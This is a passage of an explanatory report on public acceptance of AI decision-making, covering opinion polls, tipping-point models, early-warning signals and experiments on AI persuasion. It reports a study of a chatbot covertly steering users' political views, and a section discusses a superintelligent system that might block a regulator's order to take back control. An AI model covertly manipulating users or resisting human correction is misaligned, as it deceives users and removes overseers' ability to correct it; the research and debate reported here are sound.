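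Other pollsters have recorded a recent decline in approval. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports Quinnipiac's finding that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier. Pew's figure rose by only two points between June 2025 and June 2026. The two results may be compatible because Pew offers the answer "equally concerned and excited", which 37% chose in 2026. People who moved from slightly hopeful to slightly worried could have given that answer both times. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, which leaves less room for mixed feelings.

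Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five random-sample surveys and finds more negative than positive views of AI in each. Roser excluded polls of online volunteers because these can be very inaccurate. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew found 3% with a random sample. Careless answers distort small percentages most, so surveys of volunteers, such as those by Rutgers and Kirchberger, are the least reliable source for the exact share of people willing to let AI decide alone.

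Most Americans would also like AI to develop more slowly. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that in an October AP-NORC poll, 64% said it was developing too fast. YouGov (2026) found 65% around the start of June, so there is no sign that opinion changed over those four months. Someone can want slower development and still let a chatbot choose their pension fund. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

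Opinion of AI can also improve quickly. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026) reports that in early October 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably, compared with 42% and 51% in September. Net favourability, the first figure minus the second, rose from −9 to +1 in a month. Among Republicans it rose from −1 to +15, but it had been +17 in December 2025. Among men aged 55 and over it was +10 in December, −10 in September and +12 in October.

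In both groups, the October rise returned opinion to about its earlier level. In September, many AI leaders had warned of the dangers of AI development and called for it to slow, which may have caused a temporary dip. If the warnings had pushed opinion past a tipping point, opinion should have kept falling after the news faded. The swing may also be partly noise. If each poll reached about 1,000 people, chance alone would move net favourability by more than eight points about one time in twenty, and the figures for subgroups are less certain.

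Few similar series exist for other countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports a mixture of concern and excitement across 37 countries, but one survey can't show how opinion is changing in each country.

### Democrats and Republicans change places

In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told the Rutgers researchers that they had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, the share had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans. The overall figure hid these shifts because it barely changed, remaining at 46%.

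The Rutgers sample was not random, but Pew's random samples show a reversal of about the same size. Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI in 2021 and 2023, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the parties were level, at 50% and 51%, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). A year later, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were mainly concerned. The gap had moved by about 22 points in three years, compared with 23 points in less than two years in the Rutgers data. By September 2026, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

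Average confidence in AI can stay flat because people follow their own party and react against the other. Suppose each one-point change in a party's confidence carries over as 0.6 points in that party in the next period and moves the other party 0.5 points in the opposite direction. If both parties gain ten points, each keeps only one point of the gain in the next period (6 − 5). If Democrats lose ten points and Republicans gain ten, the changes grow to eleven (6 + 5). Overall confidence therefore returns to its old level after any disturbance, while the gap between the parties keeps growing. A tipping point could then exist within each party without appearing in the national average.

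Nobody has measured these two influences, and the reversal may have a simpler explanation. Donald Trump returned to office between the Rutgers surveys, and Democrats may have lost confidence in a technology that his administration oversees and promotes. In early 2026, Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* found a similar reversal in views of the government's ability to regulate AI. If this explanation is right, members of each party were reacting to the same political change and not necessarily to one another.

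Attitudes to AI do not signal party loyalty as fully as the pictures of Biden and Trump did in the experiment on group identity. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. The reversal also shows that neither party's position is fixed, so a party that distrusts AI now may not distrust it for long.

### More use without more approval

Use of AI grew quickly while overall confidence in it stayed flat. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in August 2026. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025. Rutgers also found that the share who said AI made them angry rose from 19% to 30% between November 2024 and August 2026. Quinnipiac's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*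 (2026) reports that Americans are using AI more while their views of it worsen.

People can consistently use AI and disapprove of it, because most use is not delegation. Using AI also benefits the user immediately, while many of the harms people fear, such as job losses, would fall on society as a whole. In Pew's 2026 survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years.

Nearly a third of employed adults in the Rutgers survey said that their job required them to use AI. Their use is weak evidence of their views, and it could continue even if they came to oppose AI strongly.

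The surveys offer limited support for the idea that people approve of AI more as they get used to it, as GrowSF argues happened with robotaxis. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 17% of Americans expected AI to affect the country positively over the next decade, while 42% expected negative effects. In the center's *AI W38 Topline*, which breaks down answers from February and March 2026, heavy users were less negative than non-users, but 34% of them were still negative and only 23% positive. Even if use caused the entire difference and everyone became a heavy user, positive views would rise only from 17% to 23%, and negative views would still outnumber them.

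Experience with AI also doesn't seem to give people much basis for judging when to rely on it. Rutgers asked respondents whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily users got 49% right, compared with 48% for respondents overall, although 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works. Some people may therefore delegate more as they grow more confident, without getting better at spotting mistakes.

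### EY's 16% and the 25% critical mass

The consulting firm EY draws a bolder conclusion from the gap between use and approval, telling business leaders that the only remaining question is how quickly acceptance of autonomous AI will spread. In its survey of 18,152 people in 23 markets, 84% had used AI in the previous six months and 16% had used AI that acts without human intervention (EY, 2026). The full report, *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026), argues that shifts in acceptance rarely happen gradually, and that what once seemed radical can become routine "almost overnight".

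EY sells advice to companies that are adopting AI, so it gains if executives believe they must act soon. The report cites only experience for its claim about sudden shifts and gives no data on how earlier ones unfolded. The growth in its own figures looks gradual. Between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, the uses that grew most were travel planning and customer support, each up eight points. Use of self-driving vehicles rose from 5% to 9%. This steady growth is not evidence that a jump is coming, though it does not rule one out.

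The 16% also covers very different activities. In the same survey, 10% had let an AI agent buy something for them, 11% had let AI refill a shopping cart, 11% had let it manage banking tasks, and 9% had used a self-driving vehicle. If the 16% consists of people who had done at least one of these, they reported between two and three each on average. Either a small group of enthusiasts or careless respondents who said yes to everything would produce this pattern. Letting software reorder routine shopping is also hardly consequential enough to count as delegation.

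The respondents also wanted limits. For financial investments, only 14% preferred AI to act on its own, while 53% preferred it as an assistant and 33% wouldn't use it. Two thirds of all respondents considered human oversight essential. EY's *UK embraces AI at scale* (2026) reports that 74% of people in Britain had used AI recently, but only 14% were comfortable with fully autonomous AI.

EY's 16% and the 25% from the naming experiment describe different kinds of groups, so the nine-point gap between them doesn't show how close autonomous AI is to becoming the norm. The 25% were a committed minority trying to replace a convention, while EY's 16% had used autonomous AI at least once in six months. These users may stop whenever it disappoints them, and most were presumably trying to save time, not to change anyone else's behaviour. If they shop or bank with AI at home, other people may never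 know.

Even if all of them were committed, 25% would be the wrong benchmark. Under the decision rule that Centola and colleagues used, with a memory of twelve encounters, a starting level of 16% could lead to any of these outcomes:

| Who the 16% are and what they gain | What happens to the new behaviour |
|---|---|
| People free to change their minds, with no private benefit | It dies out |
| People who never give it up, with no private benefit | It stays at about 16% |
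| People who never give it up, with a private benefit worth half as much as matching others | Nearly everyone adopts it |

EY's 16% is not enough to determine which of these cases applies, because that depends on how committed the users are, what they gain, and how strongly others respond to them.

### Which of the two could tip

Use of AI and approval of it can change in different ways. Private use of a chatbot is often worthwhile whatever other people do, so it can grow or shrink without a tipping point. Approval and open use at work are more exposed to other people's judgement, and the stronger that pressure is, the more likely a tipping point becomes.

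When institutions make the decisions, the relevant behaviour is whether people object. A bank or an exam board can delegate decisions as long as few enough people complain, and the number of chatbot users is little help in predicting when they will. In England in 2020, the grading algorithm was used almost universally until it was withdrawn, so a survey of use would have given no warning. Private survey answers can also miss such a change if people keep their unease to themselves until others speak up.

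Outright rejection of AI could also keep approval from tipping. In the network model by Wiedermann and colleagues, adoption rose smoothly when only 58% of the population were open to a behaviour. Based on the Rutgers figures, at most 46% to 55% of people are open to any use of AI in decisions such as hiring and parole. If the rest never changed their minds and the model's other assumptions held, acceptance would grow gradually and stop at around half the population. But survey answers are seldom that firm. Republicans' confidence in AI, for example, rose by 11 points in under two years.

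### The dispute over superintelligent AI

Axios reported on 25 November 2026, in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. That month, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, publicly supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

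Anthropic told Axios that it trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. All three executives run or represent competing businesses, so each had a commercial reason to present himself as a defender of human control.

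There is a serious argument for the view that Axios attributed to some employees. If a system made better decisions than people about medical treatment or disaster relief, insisting on human control would lead to avoidable deaths. The opposing argument is that people might be unable to take power back if the system turned out to have bad aims or they had misjudged its abilities. Amodei's distinction partly addresses this. Both driving and governing can be delegation in the sense used here, but a regulator can order robotaxis off the freeway, as California did that same month, while a system that governed the regulator might block such an order.

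The surveys don't show which side the public would take, because they all predate the dispute and none included a question about handing government to a superintelligent system. The closest evidence is a September Quinnipiac poll, cited by Roser, in which 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. People with that worry would probably side with Altman and Wang on superintelligence, but many may still be happy to let AI drive them home.

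## Warning signals and the used electric car test

Surveys measure how many people accept something, but that number can be similar whether a population is about to tip or nowhere near tipping. In the threshold model, a slightly wider spread of thresholds raised adoption by only a few percentage points but brought the population close to a jump to nearly 100%. The time adoption takes to settle after a disturbance increases much more as a tipping point approaches. Ecologists and climate scientists use this slowdown as a warning sign, and one team has looked for it in public interest in electric cars.

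### Shocks that take longer to fade

Suppose acceptance of AI has a resting level and news keeps knocking it up or down. Let x(t) be the distance from that level in period t, in percentage points. A simple model of what happens next is

x(t + 1) = a·x(t) + e(t),

where a is the share of the deviation that survives into the next period and e(t) is a new random shock. A shock's half-life is ln 0.5/ln a, which is one period if a is 0.5 and about 6.6 periods if a is 0.9.

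Shocks that linger add to the ones that follow, so the fluctuations also get wider. Let V be the variance of x, meaning its average squared deviation, and σ² the variance of the shocks. Each period, the old deviation contributes a²V and the new shock contributes σ². If V is steady, then V = a²V + σ², which gives

V = σ²/(1 − a²).

As a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples, from 1.3σ² to 5.3σ², although the shocks are no larger. The correlation between one period's deviation and the next, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, equals a.

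In the threshold model, a is the response slope at the resting level. With an average threshold of 25% and a standard deviation of 10 points, the slope is 0.21 and a shock halves in less than half a period. With a standard deviation of 12 points, the slope is 0.72 and halving takes about two periods. The slope reaches 1 just as the resting level disappears, and by then shocks hardly fade. This slowdown in recovery, called critical slowing down, also precedes a collapse in adoption. If the average threshold is 75% and the standard deviation is still 12 points, adoption can rest at 96%, where the slope is again 0.72.

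Global Tipping Points (2023), a research project that supported the car study, describes two ways to detect the slowdown in a society. Researchers can time its recovery from known shocks or track autocorrelation and variance over a long period.

### Five years of car adverts

Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025), in *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*, did both with records from Autotrader, the UK's largest car-selling website. They calculated the daily share of advert views that went to fully electric cars from the start of 2018 to July 2023. About 94% of the adverts were for used cars. They treated the dominance of petrol and diesel as the stable state and asked whether it was becoming less stable.

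The electric share was small but growing, and a growing series has high autocorrelation because neighbouring days are more alike than days a year apart. Boulton and colleagues therefore subtracted a moving average with a bandwidth of 50 days and analysed what was left. They calculated autocorrelation and variance over a two-year window, moved the window forward a day at a time, and checked whether the results rose. They measured the trend with Kendall's τ, which ranges from −1 for a series that always falls to 1 for one that always rises. It was 0.76 for autocorrelation (p = 0.016) and 0.89 for variance (p < 0.001).

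Interest in electric cars also spiked five times. Two spikes followed government announcements in 2020 about banning new petrol cars, one followed a fuel shortage in September 2021, and two followed jumps in fuel prices in March and June 2022. Boulton and colleagues counted the days after each spike until interest had fallen three quarters of the way back. From the third spike on, each recovery took longer than the one before, and the last took more than six times as long as the one in November 2020. In the simple model, that would correspond to *a* rising from 0.5 to 0.89.

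However, the kinds of shock also changed. An announcement is news for a day or two, but petrol can stay expensive for weeks, and people may keep looking at electric cars throughout that time. Boulton and colleagues argue that measuring each recovery relative to its own spike controls for differences between events. This adjusts for the size of the reaction but not for how long its cause lasted, so the longer recoveries could reflect longer fuel crises.

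Variance has a similar problem. If daily swings are proportional to the electric share, tripling the share multiplies the variance by nine with no change in a. Subtracting the trend doesn't remove this effect. The autocorrelation is therefore better evidence than the variance, although its result is weaker.

Boulton and colleagues then split the adverts into £5,000 price bands, because cheaper electric cars were likely to match petrol cars on price first. In the bands from £10,000 to £20,000, the electric share of views rose sharply from December 2022, after both indicators had risen. They found the same pattern for all cars under £35,000, and concluded that these parts of the market may already have tipped. Autocorrelation rose in bands up to about £70,000.

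Most of the trends in individual bands were not statistically significant, especially for autocorrelation. Boulton and colleagues also looked at the data to pick out the bands that seemed to have tipped, which makes it easier to find a warning before the tipping point. Much of the upturn also has an ordinary explanation. Sales of new electric cars surged in 2020. Cars from that surge started coming off three-year leases in March 2023, and the extra supply pushed used prices down. Many buyers could have reacted to the lower prices without paying attention to one another.

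### What the referees doubted

In the journal's published peer review, referee Lennart Baumgärtner asked Boulton and colleagues what a tipping point means for a technology that spreads along an S-curve. They replied that it is the point at which one more adopter ultimately triggers adoption by most of the rest. But an S-curve can arise without any such point, as in the Bass model.

Baumgärtner also noted that five recovery times without error bars can't establish a trend. Boulton and colleagues agreed, and conceded that the spikes break the method's assumption of purely random noise. Baumgärtner objected to the two-year window too, because a single spike affects every window that contains it. They answered that the rise persisted with shorter windows and with a narrower moving average that filtered out the spikes. Even so, five and a half years contain fewer than three non-overlapping two-year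 windows.

His most technical objection concerned the p-values. To find out how often such trends arise by chance, Boulton and colleagues had shuffled the daily deviations 10,000 times and repeated the analysis. Shuffling destroys any link between one day and the next, which they replied was the purpose. But this compares the data with a market that has no memory, and the relevant comparison is a market whose memory stays constant. *Early-warning signals for Dansgaard-Oeschger events in a high-resolution ice core record*, a study of ancient climate shifts, used artificial series with randomised phases, which keep the average memory of the original. It also checked how often signals appeared before randomly chosen dates. With 26 price bands, one or two would pass the usual 5% test by chance.

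The second referee, Gianluca Grimalda, thought it would take "a big leap of faith" to predict a switch to electric cars from a few slow recoveries. He pointed out that a market could have a range of stable mixtures of petrol and electric cars instead of two extremes. Boulton and colleagues replied that one engine technology had come to dominate before, in the early 1900s, and that electric cars now get cheaper and easier to charge as more people buy them. They accepted that a tipping point was "not yet firmly established" and softened their wording. Grimalda also suggested combining several indicators, such as sales, investment and web searches, and Boulton and colleagues reported that a companion study had found similar signals in sales data from China and Europe.

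### Sales since the study

Boulton and colleagues expected that a tipping point in sales might follow the one in interest. Electric cars made up 1.8% of used-car sales in the third quarter of 2023 (Stone, *SMMT*), 2.8% a year later (Fleetpoint, 2025) and 4.0% in the third quarter of 2025 (Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders (SMMT), *Used EV market enjoys record uptake*). Allan (2026), in *EVs lead the charge as used car market grows*, puts the share at around 5% in the third quarter of 2026.

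That is a gain of roughly one percentage point a year. If each sale were making the next one more likely, the yearly gains should be growing at this early stage. SMMT's *Used car market returns to growth as EV sales accelerate* (2026) reports a record 5.5% share for electric cars in the second quarter of 2026, but petrol and diesel still had 86.7%.

Slow sales don't refute the study, though, because supply limits how many used electric cars people can buy. Electric cars made up about 5% of all cars on the road in March 2026, close to their share of used sales (Autotrader, 2026). Interest in electric cars is much higher among newer cars. Electric models drew just under a quarter of enquiries about cars up to five years old in April and 21% in May, according to Autotrader's *Monthly Market Intelligence May 2026* (2026).

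Those months followed the outbreak of war in the Middle East, which had raised fuel prices. Ian Plummer, an Autotrader executive, said in March that earlier peaks in interest, such as the one in 2022, had not led to sustained increases in purchases. Autotrader's *Middle East conflict giving a 'sugar rush' to electric vehicle market* (2026) quotes him as saying that such spikes "simply don't last". Two of the five shocks in the study were from 2022. If petrol's dominance was weakening then, interest should take longer to fall back after the 2026 shock than after those two, or not fall back at all. Researchers could test this with Autotrader's daily records.

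New cars are a less useful test because the government sets targets for them. Xinhua's *Britain's new car market records strongest September since 2017* (2026) reports that electric cars made up 26.2% of registrations in the first nine months of 2026, below the 33% required for the year. Manufacturers discount electric cars to get closer to the target, so the electric share can rise even if buyers don't influence one another.

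### When the signals fail

A large enough shock can push a population past its tipping point even if its recovery from small disturbances has not slowed beforehand. In the threshold model with a standard deviation of 10, adoption recovers quickly from small disturbances. But if a few large employers switched their staff to AI and raised adoption above the 14.4% tipping point, everyone would eventually adopt. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* adds that researchers who study only cases where a shift occurred may still find apparent warnings before it.

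Even when there is a slowdown, it may take too long to detect. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, a study of an ocean current, calculated how much data a reliable warning needs. Close to the tipping point, random fluctuations will on average push the system past it in less time than that data must cover.

Conditions can also change too fast for warning signals to work. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, argue that a warning is useful only if outside conditions change much more slowly than the system recovers, the noise is small and the trend continues. They also find that when a slow system tips and drives a faster one, warnings about the fast system may appear only while the slow one is already tipping. Patients' acceptance of AI triage could behave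 like this if hospitals copied one another in buying it. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) notes that conventional signals often miss shifts caused by rapid change, and suggests that machine learning may do better. In England in 2020, the grading algorithm lasted four days after the A-level results, which left no time to observe a series of recoveries.

False alarms are just as much of a problem. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show warning signals although they have no tipping point. The straight-line response discussed earlier is a simple example. If its slope rises from 0.5 to 0.9 because people copy one another more, shocks last longer and the variance quadruples, but the population still has only one resting level and is not about to tip.

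Variance can also rise because the shocks get bigger. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* found rising variability before financial crashes without the slowdown that should accompany it. A third cause is growth in the quantity being measured. Bentley, Maddison and colleagues (2014), in *Social tipping points and Earth systems dynamics*, discuss a claim that Twitter activity showed warning signals before Halloween and Christmas. People know when a holiday is coming and tweet about it more as it approaches, which raises both variance and autocorrelation.

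Evidence from models of health behaviour is mixed. In *Early-warning signals for infectious diseases with a social-media compartment*, variance and autocorrelation in simulated social-media activity predicted outbreaks no better than chance. The same paper cites work by Pananos and colleagues in which such signals detected a decline in vaccination, which is closer to a loss of public acceptance than an outbreak is.

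### Measuring thresholds and connections

Bentley and colleagues doubt that methods developed for lakes and ice sheets suit societies. Their example is the number of banks in Britain, which grew by about 2.7% a year until 1810 and then shrank by about 1.2% a year for two centuries. No observer at the time recorded anything that would have predicted the change. Bentley and colleagues recommend measuring people's thresholds, how much these differ, and who is connected to whom, because these make a cascade possible.

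To measure thresholds, a survey could ask doctors how many of their colleagues would have to rely on a diagnostic system before they did. If the true standard deviation of the thresholds were 12 points, 1,000 honest answers would give an estimate of it with a margin of error of about half a point. That is enough to tell 12 from 10, but telling 12 from 12.2, which is roughly where adoption jumps in the threshold model, would take several thousand doctors. Some would also misjudge their own thresholds, and people who hide what they think may not answer honestly.

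Connections between people may provide a separate warning signal. Phillips, Anand and Bauch (2020), in *Spatial early warning signals of social and epidemiological tipping points*, simulated opinions about vaccines on a social network and tested whether patterns among neighbours, such as how far they agree, could predict a wave of refusal. *Early warning signals from the periphery* treats the strength of social influence as something to observe separately. For AI, that would mean measuring the response slope directly instead of inferring it from how opinion fluctuates. At the slope of 0.37 from Judek's experiment, a shock would shrink by more than half within one period, which suggests that no tipping point was near at the levels of adoption tested.

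### Why monthly polls are too coarse

A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points. Suppose a scandal lowers acceptance by four points. If acceptance recovers half of the remaining drop each month (a = 0.5), it is still half a point below its old level after three months. If it recovers only a tenth each month (a = 0.9), it is still 2.9 points below. The difference of 2.4 points is smaller than the margin of error of a single poll, so the poll could not reliably distinguish a resilient public from one close to tipping.

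Tracking variance or autocorrelation doesn't solve the problem. Suppose opinion receives random monthly shocks with a standard deviation of one point. Sampling error adds 2.5 to the variance of the poll results, whatever the public is doing:

| Value of a | Half-life of a shock | Variance of true opinion | Variance of poll results | Autocorrelation of poll results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 month | 1.3 | 3.8 | 0.17 |
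| 0.7 | 1.9 months | 2.0 | 4.5 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 months | 5.3 | 7.8 | 0.61 |

With sampling error included, the fourfold rise in variance shrinks to a doubling. Two years of monthly polls also yield only 24 results, which gives the autocorrelation a margin of error of about 0.4. A rise in autocorrelation from 0.5 to 0.7 would be too small to detect. Even a rise to 0.9 would be hard to establish by comparing one two-year period with the next, which would take four years. Interviewing 10,000 people a month would remove most of the sampling error but would still leave only 24 results. Pew's question about concern over AI, one of the best series available, has been asked only about once a year.

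### Records that could work for AI

Daily logs of what people do with AI systems would come closer to the car data. Suppose a hospital network's software makes 20,000 recommendations a day and staff override 10% of them. Chance alone would move the daily rate by about 0.2 points, compared with 1.6 points for a poll of 1,000 people. Two years of logs would give 730 readings, enough to estimate the autocorrelation to within about 0.07.

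Each record would look different depending on whether people currently delegate little and may be about to accept more, or delegate a lot and may be about to stop:

| What to record | Before a shift towards acceptance | Before a shift towards rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides of the system's recommendations | Good news lowers them, and they take longer each time to return to their high level | A publicised mistake raises them, and they take longer each time to fall back |
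| Opt-outs by patients or customers who ask for a human | A long queue makes more people accept the AI, and they are slower each time to go back to asking for a human | Bad news raises opt-outs, and the rise lasts longer each time |
| Approvals that staff give without opening the case | A busy week raises them, and careful checking resumes more slowly each time | An error makes staff check more, and the old routine returns more slowly each time |
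| The response slope, measured repeatedly | It rises towards 1 near the present low level of adoption | It rises towards 1 near the present high level |

Unreviewed approvals matter because a human signature does not prove that anyone checked. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that oversight can become a rubber stamp when people are rushed and the machine supplies the default answer. Someone who approves a result two seconds after a scan appears has probably delegated the decision, regardless of the hospital's policy.

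None of these records can be interpreted on its own. Staff also override the software less when it improves, or out of obedience when employers punish them for overruling it, and a new default button can change approvals overnight. Comparing recoveries is most reliable when the shocks are similar and short. A robotaxi company could compare how bookings recovered after the December 2025 blackout in San Francisco and after later breakdowns, but it would have to account for the number of cars it had on the road.

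Measuring the response slope avoids some of these problems because the experimenter controls what people learn about others, but it requires large samples. In the robotaxi experiment suggested earlier, a margin of error of 0.1 on the slope would require about 3,600 people in each group. Repeating the experiment every few months would be expensive, but it could detect a rise in the slope from 0.5 to 0.8 well before a visible jump in adoption.

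### Attempts so far

Studies of tipping points in reliance on AI seem to be simulations so far, with no published test of warning signals on real records of acceptance. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulated 400 people who could do a task alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or check it. They could see how many of their contacts had accepted answers unchecked. As the influence of this information rose from zero to its maximum, the share of tasks in which people checked the AI fell from 29% to 0.2%.

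A simplified version of the model has a tipping point only if θs is greater than 4, where s is the strength of the influence and θ is how consistently people choose the option that looks better to them. The steepest slope in that version is θs/4, so this is the same as requiring a response slope above 1. In the full simulation, θs reached 6, but people differed from one another and kept learning, and the change was smooth. Populations that began with high trust reached the same final state as those that began with low trust, so there was no hysteresis. Biswas therefore expects checking to decline gradually in practice, which would be harder to notice than a sudden switch.

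*The enrichment paradox* (2026) simulates people who lose their own skills as they rely on a more capable AI. Without random fluctuations, the model stays stable until the AI's capability reaches 1, the top of the scale. With random fluctuations, the steepest loss of skill comes at about 0.85. If real dependence on AI works this way, a forecast that leaves out the fluctuations would come too late.

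Biswas lists what a study of real workplaces would have to measure, including how often people check AI output and how much their checking depends on what they see their colleagues do. Employers and AI companies hold most of the logs that researchers could use to measure this. For a first test, one of them would have to share its records, as Autotrader did.

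## Experiments on persuasion by AI

Strikes, exam results and power cuts have influenced public opinion of automated decisions. AI can also influence opinion directly, because chatbots can argue with millions of people at once. They might persuade people to leave more decisions to AI, or to take decisions back. Experiments show that AI changes political opinions very effectively when people agree to discuss a subject with it, but much less so in everyday use. Researchers have hardly studied whether AI can persuade people to accept its own authority.

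### Debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that was trying to change their mind, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

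The human persuaders had strong incentives. They included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for a second attempt after eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The other persuaders were ordinary online workers, 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament among 1,154 such workers, and professional canvassers.

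| Persuader | Change in agreement compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 points |
| Debaters | 8.3 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

AI's lead over every group is too large to be due to chance, but the debaters' gain from coaching could be. The fourth experiment tested whether persuasion affected people's actions. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers whose firm had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21 pence. Donating such a small sum is very different from letting an AI choose one's medical treatment.

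*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Firm loyalties reduce the effect. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that, two months before the 2024 US election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by only 3.9 points on a 100-point scale.

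### What makes AI persuasive

Much of AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. In the debate experiments, AI wrote almost 300 words per message in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation, down from about 37.

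Across 13 conditions with different human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. These are correlations, so other features of longer and faster messages may also matter. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false. An earlier UK study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The most information-dense arguments in that study tended to be less accurate, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*.

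People may also resist AI less than they resist one another. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which all participants chatted with a language model, but some believed their partner was human. Those who thought they were talking to AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many assumed that the AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in challenging it. This may not explain AI's lead over the debaters, because participants in the experiments with debaters did not know whether their partner was an AI. It could matter more with ordinary chatbots, which people know are AI.

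Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned some of their 3,208 participants that developers or others can instruct language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. This short warning cut opinion change by about half without significantly lowering trust in AI. So people can become more resistant to AI's arguments without becoming less willing to use it.

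### How long the effect lasts

Most of the persuasive effect fades within months. In the *Levers* study, 36% to 42% of it remained after one month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the conversations about Save the Children, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

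If persuasion changed only private opinion, a single campaign for or against AI would therefore have little lasting effect. The effect could last longer if people acted on their new opinion while they held it and others followed them, because the followers would keep the behaviour going after the influence of the original arguments had faded.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Participants in these experiments were paid to discuss a subject the researchers had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot, let American voters get used to it for four weeks, then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against one group's views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone,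 whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The covert arguments moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7). The open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert arguments had a small effect of 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the open conversation's effect.

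One reason is that opportunities were rare. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users in that group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features that steered people towards economic topics. But rarity does not fully explain the result, because the third of users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third and were no more persuaded. The covert arguments were also brief, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

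The timing of the measurements also favoured the open conversation, because participants answered the final questions immediately after it but days or weeks after many of the covert arguments. Among users who had an opening for a covert argument in the last 24 hours, the effect of the covert arguments was 0.099 standard deviations, still less than a third of the effect of the open conversation.

Covert persuasion can also harm the company behind it. Users in the covert group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI's persuasive power has yet to show up outside experiments. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) also says that real-world influence may be harder to achieve than the experiments suggest.

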